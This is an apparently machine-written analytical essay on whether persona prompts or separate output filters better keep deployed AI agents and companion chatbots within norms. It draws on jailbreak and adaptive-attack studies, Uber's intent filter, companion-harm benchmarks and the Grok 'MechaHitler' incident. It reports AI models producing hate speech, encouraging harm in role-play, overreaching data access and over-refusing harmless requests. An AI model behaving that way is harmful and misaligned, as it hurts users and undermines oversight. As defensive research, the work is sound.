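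Anthropic presents the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But in the same paper, the rebuilt version of the first design refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the drop probably came from changes other than the new design, such as where the developers set the threshold.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found some for the version with two filters, after considerable effort and with automated tools. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who does the testing.

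Later filters show the trade-off between violations and false blocks in a widely used product. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than for earlier models, so the filters also block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A revised filter against hacking misuse flagged more harmless coding requests than the one it replaced. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut by about 85% the number of biology queries that the system handed to a less capable model. This is a relative reduction, so it does not give the remaining false-block rate.

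These filters cover a few very dangerous subjects, and Anthropic has spent thousands of hours testing them. A brokerage could train a filter on its own rules in a similar way, but it should not expect the same error rates without similar effort.

### A prompt and a filter that changed places

Prompts and filters have both repeatedly looked strong against fixed attacks, then failed once attackers adapted to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore let their attackers optimise against each safeguard separately. Two of their seven safeguards closely match the methods compared here. One was a system prompt that encouraged the model to refuse harmful requests but gave it no persona, and the other was a guard model that checked both requests and replies.

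They used two automated attackers that searched in different ways. The first evaluated a median of 720 candidate messages per harmful request and the second only 24. These are the results on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, along with the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered:

| Set-up | First attacker succeeded | Second attacker succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
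|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Safety prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The prompt gave no protection against the first attacker, while the guard stopped almost all of its attempts. The prompt cut the second attacker's successes by two thirds, but the guard barely reduced them. Alotaibi and Ahmed defend the guard by pointing out that 81% of the second attacker's attempts failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard.

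A company that had tested its safeguards against only one of these attackers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which to keep. Still, the result doesn't justify relying on the prompt, because the second attacker made far fewer attempts and a longer search might well have defeated it, as the first attacker's did. The prompt also caused more false refusals than the guard, and on a second set of 400 harmless requests it refused 86%, compared with 35% for the guard and 16% for the unprotected model.

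### What the combination achieved

Using both the prompt and the guard might help if they fail against different attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven safeguards together, including these two, but only with the first kind of attacker. It succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%), compared with 9 of 300 (3.0%) against the guard alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven safeguards together refused 83% of the harmless requests, more than three times as many as the guard alone.

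The high refusal rate comes partly from interactions between safeguards. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused those 60 and 23 others, because some safeguards alter what the next one receives.

Without the guard, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks. The best of them alone let through 65%, so stacking helped, but by less than expected based on the separate tests, which implied a rate of 47%. An attacker who faces the whole stack looks for a message that passes every safeguard, and separate tests can't measure how easy such a message is to find.

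The researchers also attacked four pairs of defenses. One pair combined the safety prompt with a probe, and attacks succeeded 76% of the time against the pair and 73% against the better of the two alone. This is weak evidence against combining a prompt with a filter, because the probe alone had blocked none of the first attacker's messages. The researchers did not attack the prompt and the guard model as a pair, or test the second attacker against the full stack. The most useful measurement for a company choosing between a role and a filter is therefore still missing, both for a plain safety prompt and for a persona.

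### What makes failures independent

A filter keeps running after an attacker has gotten the model to abandon its role. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic made this argument when a researcher said that Fable 5's protections had failed, pointing out that the classifiers are separate from the model. Because they are separate, defeating one safeguard doesn't switch off the other, but a single well-disguised message can still get past both.

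Safeguards that use different information are more likely to fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. The probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activity, gave scores that agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they tested it on, which somewhat inflates the results, although equal weights did nearly as well for the best combination.

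Yang gives a convenient measure of how much protection a second safeguard adds:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two independent safeguards give n = 2, and two equally good ones that always fail together give n = 1. For example, if each misses 10% of dangerous actions and both miss 5%, then n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.10 ≈ 1.3. Yang's pairs of prompted judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4, while pairs of a judge and coded rules scored between 1.9 and 2.1. (These figures count an action as missed if the guard only referred it to a person.)

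Improving one safeguard does not necessarily improve the combined system. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the share of dangerous actions that the coded rules missed fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But every group of three judges already caught the additional actions these rules caught. Someone who knows the coded rules can also write an action that matches none of them.

Coded rules add little when they don't address the danger at hand. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tested protections for groups of cooperating agents against several collections of attacks. Without any guard, 27.1% of attacks succeeded. Coded rules applied to the whole system reduced this only to 26.4%, while a guard on each agent reduced it to 7.8%. Adding a check on the meaning of what the whole system was doing reduced it to 5.1%, stopping about a third of the attacks that had passed the agents' own guards. In one case, an agent's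 own guard had let a task about one student's quiz expand into access to every student's records.

Deciding how much of the conversation a filter should read is harder. Wolf and colleagues' theory supports a filter that reads only the reply, since hostile text elsewhere in the conversation can't influence such a filter. The disguised replies in Anthropic's tests are a reason to read the whole conversation. A company could run one filter of each kind, but the extra filter would probably add false blocks, and Ball and colleagues' proofs suggest that some harmful replies could still get past both.

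When a norm depends on facts, an agent's tools are a safer source for them than the conversation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tested agents on users who made false claims about their entitlements to obtain changes that the policy forbids. These users succeeded in 20.0% of attempts against an ordinary agent, 12.5% when a guard checked the agent's actions, and 8.7% when a system guided the agent through the whole procedure and required evidence from its tools before each step. The paper's explanation for the last result is that a user's unsupported word could no longer satisfy a requirement.

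A brokerage can apply this to some of the adviser's rules. If the software takes a client's identity and account type from the firm's own records, a persuasive story may still sway the adviser's responses, but it can't change the data the action guard checks. The software has no such record to check for the rule against guaranteeing returns.

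## Evidence from deployed agents and companion chatbots

A company that runs an agent for customers has to limit delays and handle odd but harmless requests, while its staff keep changing the agent's instructions. Evidence from deployment covers these conditions better than laboratory tests do, but it rarely compares role conditioning with output filters directly.

### A filter written from the agent's role

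*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. The filter starts from a description of each agent's job and uses two lists written in ordinary language. One lists allowed intents, which are the kinds of request and reply that belong to the job, and the other lists blocked intents, which the filter should stop, such as known attacks. Despite the filter's name, the lists contain no character, traits or manner, so they resemble the rules in a role specification more than a persona.

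A language model drafts the first list of allowed intents by inferring the agent's purpose from its code, tools and system prompt. The filter then runs in shadow mode, evaluating real messages without blocking any, and Uber adds any legitimate requests that the list left out. The filter's text therefore comes partly from the agent's role description.

The filter checks the customer's request before the agent receives it, and the agent's final reply before the customer receives it. The same language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, makes both checks and outputs a single token, allow or block. It classifies each message separately from the earlier conversation and does not check the agent's tool calls.

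Because the customer has to wait for both checks, Uber wanted at least 90% of them to take less than 100 milliseconds. The chosen model took a median of 95 milliseconds in selection tests, and 19 to 25 milliseconds in later tests on a specialised serving system, not counting network delays. Uber accepted weaker protection to meet the time limit. A slower model, which took 150 milliseconds, let through 7% of a set of attacks, compared with 15% for the chosen model, though it also blocked slightly more legitimate requests.

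### Allowed and blocked intents

Pal and colleagues built PAGE to compare versions of the filter. It contains 2,180 labelled messages, both user requests and agent replies, for four imaginary agents that handle office files, Slack messages, banking and travel. The out-of-scope messages are mostly sensible requests sent to the wrong agent, such as asking the travel agent to make a bank transfer. The results below cover 2,000 of the messages, excluding 180 that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one.

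| What the filter received | Accuracy | Out-of-scope messages caught | Attacks caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| Allowed intents | 93.2% | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| Allowed intents, refined once | 95.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| Blocked intents | 71.2% | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| Allowed and blocked intents | 94.9% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

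A general description was enough to catch most attacks, because an attempt to steal data looks suspicious whichever agent receives it. Out-of-scope messages were harder to recognise. The refined list of allowed intents raised detection from 57.3% to 93.5% without blocking more legitimate messages. The list of blocked intents caught only 14.5%, because it mainly described attacks and could not cover everything outside a travel agent's purpose.

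Using both lists caught more bad messages of every kind but also doubled the false blocks. About half of PAGE's messages should be blocked, whereas in ordinary use most messages are legitimate. If 1% of 10,000 messages were bad, adding the second list would stop about three more bad messages and block about 450 more legitimate ones.

The test favours the list of allowed intents because Pal and colleagues based the labels on that list, which a filter with only a general description did not have. They also refined the list by studying the filter's mistakes on the test messages. In a separate check, they scored each version on messages that had played no part in writing it, and accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%. The gain is probably not just memorisation, but the labels for these unseen messages were also based on the list.

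The test didn't include an agent, so it can't show how many out-of-scope requests an agent would have declined because of its own prompt. Pal and colleagues also report combined results for the two checkpoints, so we can't tell how much the check on replies contributed.

Despite these limits, the results suggest that a filter may need the role description as much as the model does. Information about the job made the largest difference for messages that were harmless in themselves, and AgentPolicyForge also gave its guards the policy. If filters do need the role description, writing a good one is useful even to a company that keeps its filter, because the filter can use the same text.

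The preference for allowed intents probably doesn't extend to every norm. If an agent acting as an investment adviser says "This fund is guaranteed to pay eight per cent", a scope check would let the reply through because it is about investments. Someone still has to write a rule that prohibits guarantees.

Sharing text also creates a security risk. Pal and colleagues had several models attack the filter with different amounts of inside knowledge. The filter blocked more than 90% of attacks in most conditions, but only a little over 85% when the most capable attacker had the exact list of allowed intents. They consider such a leak unlikely, but their threat model includes attempts to extract an agent's system prompt, and a stolen prompt would reveal much of the list.

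In production, the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of forbidden ones. To estimate such rates, Uber has a stronger model classify real traffic without access to the filter's decisions, and people then review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. Pal and colleagues don't give sample sizes for these rates. Uber's software also rejects 2.1% of the filter's inputs without evaluating them because they are too long. If the false-block rate excludes those inputs, the system may block more than 1% of legitimate messages. Neither rate measures how often the agents would have broken a norm without the filter.

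### Simulated conversations with companions

Uber's agents have narrow jobs, but a companion chatbot plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, and can discuss almost any topic. Also in October 2026, *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions. In every conversation, another model played the user, with instructions to press for a particular kind of harmful behaviour. The companion received only a short description of its character's name, personality and relationship with the user, so the study tested a persona without rules of conduct.

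The 1,300 settings covered 13 kinds of harm, from hate speech to manipulation. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn conversations contained the harmful behaviour. At seven turns, the rate ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

Liao and colleagues conclude that longer conversations expose more risk. This is true of whole conversations, but independent failures in 9.8% of replies would have spoiled about 51% of seven-turn conversations. Their data on when conversations first went wrong allow a rough estimate of the risk per reply, among conversations that were still safe:

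| Reply | Conversations that first went wrong here | Approximate risk per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The second and third replies were the most likely to fail. Later replies failed less often, presumably because the most vulnerable conversations had already failed. The first reply failed about half as often in these conversations as in the one-turn conversations, perhaps because the simulated user pressed harder when it had only one message.

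These rates do not represent everyday use, because the researchers simulated users in the main experiment with the model that had produced the most failures in a smaller test. In that test, the share of unsafe conversations ranged from 5.1% to 18.7% depending on which model played the user.

Models that avoided general harms still broke norms that came from the relationship. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall failure rate but failed 27% of the tests for "infidelity", in which a companion might declare its love for someone other than the user. Such a declaration breaks a norm only because of the companion's role, just as a worked solution can break a norm because it comes from a tutor, so a general filter is unlikely to stop it.

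### Filters for companions

Liao and colleagues then had several filters classify the latest reply in each of 857 recorded dialogues as safe or unsafe. They tested ready-made filters with their usual policies and with the list of 13 companion harms. They also trained their own filter, CompanionGuard, on failures from the simulated conversations.

| Filter | Correct verdicts, usual policy | Correct verdicts, companion policy |
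|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.6% | 51.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna as judge | – | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | – | 72.0% |
| CompanionGuard | – | 73.5% |

About 62% of the test replies were unsafe, so a program that labeled every reply unsafe would have scored higher than all three ready-made filters. CompanionGuard's published scores imply that it caught about 74% of unsafe replies, and it wrongly flagged 27% of safe ones. It would probably flag fewer safe replies in ordinary conversations, because the safe examples in the test were difficult. Most came from conversations in which the next reply was unsafe.

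Two of the ready-made filters did slightly worse when given the companion policy. This qualifies the lesson from Uber's experiment, because a filter must also be able to apply the norm it is given.

Filtering is difficult partly because the filter has to know what to look for. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled these dialogues knowing which harm each one was testing. When it acted as a filter without that hint, it agreed with the labels only 72% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, since a reply could avoid the harm being tested but cause another.

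CompanionGuard's F1 score fell from 0.77 on the simulated test to 0.59 on 2,123 real dialogues that users of the companion app Replika had shared on Reddit. Most of the Replika dialogues were unsafe, so flagging all of them would have scored 0.88. The filters in these tests classified only recorded dialogues, so the results don't show how a user or a character would respond to a block.

### Real users and their characters

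*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) reports a study in which 102 adults in Australia who had used companion chatbots before talked to characters on a research site for a week. GPT-4.1 played all the characters, which the researchers modelled on 500 popular ones from Character.ai, a commercial platform. The prompts described each character's traits, backstory and typical scenes. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool only to label the 17,305 exchanges for analysis and did not test any filter. Two researchers then checked the flagged exchanges.

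About 17% of exchanges were flagged, and 97% of those involved violence or harassment. Sex, hate and self-harm together appeared in about 0.6% of all exchanges. During the week, violence fell from 11.6% of exchanges to 8.8%, and harassment from 8.0% to 3.8%.

Deng and colleagues suggest that risky content tends to emerge after a relationship has built up, but their figures are weak evidence that any part of a conversation is especially risky. On average, the first flagged exchange came between 13% and 46% of the way through a day's conversation, and the last between 51% and 93%. Chance alone would produce a similar pattern. Participants had about four flagged exchanges a day, and if four are scattered at random, the first comes on average 20% of the way through and the last 80%.

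Neither study compares rates of harmful content between types of character, but Deng and colleagues do compare changes in users' moods. In every group of users, moods improved after conversations with mentors and supportive friends. The results for romantic partners were mixed, and the 23 users with the most depression, loneliness and anxiety felt slightly worse after talking to them, though not to a statistically significant degree. Users chose their own characters, so differences between the users may explain some of these results.

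Some harms may not appear in any single reply, so a filter on individual replies could not catch them. For example, Deng and colleagues report that depressive symptoms rose again in one group after the week of use ended. But the group had only ten members, and the published test statistic (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.040.

### The cost of interrupting a character

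A filter that blocked every flagged exchange in this study would have interrupted users about once every six exchanges, often over harmless fiction. In one exchange, a user described cutting up an enemy, and Sukuna, a villain from an anime series, cheered him on. In another, a user called the rich "fat cats" and the superhero Miles Morales agreed. The second exchange still carried a harassment label after the researchers' checks.

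The fight scene is also a real example of a villain's role requiring behavior that a filter may forbid. CompanionSafe's policy lists simulated physical violence as a harm and makes no exception for fiction, so a filter that applied it literally would block Sukuna for acting in character. CompanionGuard receives the dialogue and the policy but not the character's description, which a role-play filter would need to distinguish a villain's threats from a friend's.

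A character can sometimes refuse without leaving the story. When a user made a crude sexual advance to Angel Dust, a character from an adult cartoon, he turned it down with a joke about the user's pick-up lines, without a filter intervening. The user's mood rating still fell from 5 to 3, and Deng and colleagues saw similar drops after some other explicit refusals. A stock refusal from a filter would presumably be more jarring, but they had none to compare. Asking the model for another draft in character instead could reduce the interruption.

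Staying in character is not always the right response. A user in the most distressed group asked a chatbot playing Walter White, the criminal from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and it chose death. The answer suits the character, but Deng and colleagues worry that the system could not tell a question about the story from one about the user's own life. Missing a real warning could be far more serious than spoiling a scene with a false alarm, so a company might reasonably accept many more interruptions for possible self-harm than for cartoon violence.

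### A few lines in Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025, a change to its instructions led it to post antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point to call itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

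To find the cause, xAI tested different parts of the instructions and blamed three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage users, and to reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech.

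These instructions mostly described a manner, as a persona does, and none called for hatred. The instruction to match a post's tone also made Grok's conduct depend on what strangers had written, which fits the theory of persona selection. A developer who edits a role only to make an agent livelier should therefore retest its conduct.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the lines xAI blamed were not in the prompts it had published. He also relayed an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking that a small change to a prompt would not push other models into Nazism. According to Maginative (2025), Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem by changing the system prompt, and he blamed the underlying model. If he was right, the old instructions brought out behaviour that training had left in place,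 and a better prompt would have only partly fixed the problem.

It is unclear what filtering Grok had at the time. After the posts appeared, xAI announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as DW reported. This suggests that Grok's posts had previously been checked too weakly or not at all. PolitiFact asked the company what it was doing about hate speech and got no answer. The company also released its next model, Grok 4, that month without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

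xAI's later documents describe a prompt and a filter working together. In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a fixed reminder of the safety policy at the start of the system prompt, plus filters on users' requests. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) added a "more robust input filter model" in November. A filter on requests might not have prevented the July posts, since Grok produced some of them without any prompting.

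A general harm filter would probably have stopped many of Grok's posts, because such filters are designed to catch text such as praise for Hitler and need no role description. A separate filter would also have kept running after an accidental change to the prompt. A filter that takes its text from the agent's instructions could lose this advantage if a bad edit affected both the instructions and the filter. Uber reduces this risk by testing each new version of its lists in shadow mode and requiring a person to approve it. A similar routine for changes to a role might have caught Grok's old instructions before the public did.

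A single incident can't show how often such failures happen. Grok's failure reached the news partly because anyone on X could read its posts. If an adviser guarantees returns in a private chat, the failure may never be reported, and when a filter quietly blocks a bad reply, reporters have nothing to write about. Published failures are not a representative sample, so counting them would not show whether roles or filters work better.

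### The same model with and without filters

Anthropic trains its models' character but also runs separate filters, such as its Constitutional Classifiers. In June 2026, it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has the full set of filters. Claude Mythos 5 runs without some of them and is available only to approved partners, initially organisations that defend computer systems.

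Fable 5's filters cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training other models on its answers. When a filter detects such a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that greater confidence in these safeguards was a large part of why the company released the model when it did.

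Anthropic added the filters to Mythos 5 because the same request can be useful or dangerous depending on who makes it. An engineer who wants to repair a program and a thief who wants to break into it may both ask for the program's flaws, and even a model with a conscientious character can't reliably tell them apart from the text. The filters were not a response to bad character. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5 showed a low level of misconduct, including deception and cooperation with misuse, similar to that of Opus 4.8.

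Separate filters let Anthropic give these customers different access without retraining the model. Approved defenders can use the model without the hacking filters, and Anthropic planned to let selected biologists use it without the biology filters but with the hacking filters still on. A developer could also describe each customer in the prompt, but customers could then try to override the model's restrictions with their own messages.

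The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes dangerous requests, and one session can contain many requests, so it is not a false-block rate. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, so it set a wide safety margin that covered most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Passing a request to a weaker model is less disruptive than refusing it, and a brokerage could similarly pass a doubtful question to a human adviser.

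Anthropic reports strong results for the filters. They kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade the filters. An outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about hacking, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. More than 1,000 hours of paid outside testing produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

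The two products have different customers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filters on a trained character. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos 5 users could explain any lower rate of misuse among them, and their jobs could explain any additional requests for hacking help.

### A comparison group for a deployed agent

Companies rarely publish results from comparable customers with and without a filter, or with and without a role. A company could test a role using a shadow mode like Uber's, by randomly assigning customers to agents with two different role descriptions and running the same filter on both groups in that mode. Reviewers who do not know which role produced a reply would then check the replies the filter flagged and a sample of those it passed.

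Shadow mode suits only norms whose violation does little harm, because every bad reply still reaches a customer. For the ban on promising guaranteed returns, a brokerage should keep blocking replies that break it and count the bad ones before delivery. It would also have to record the agent's first drafts, since a blocked reply changes what the client writes next.
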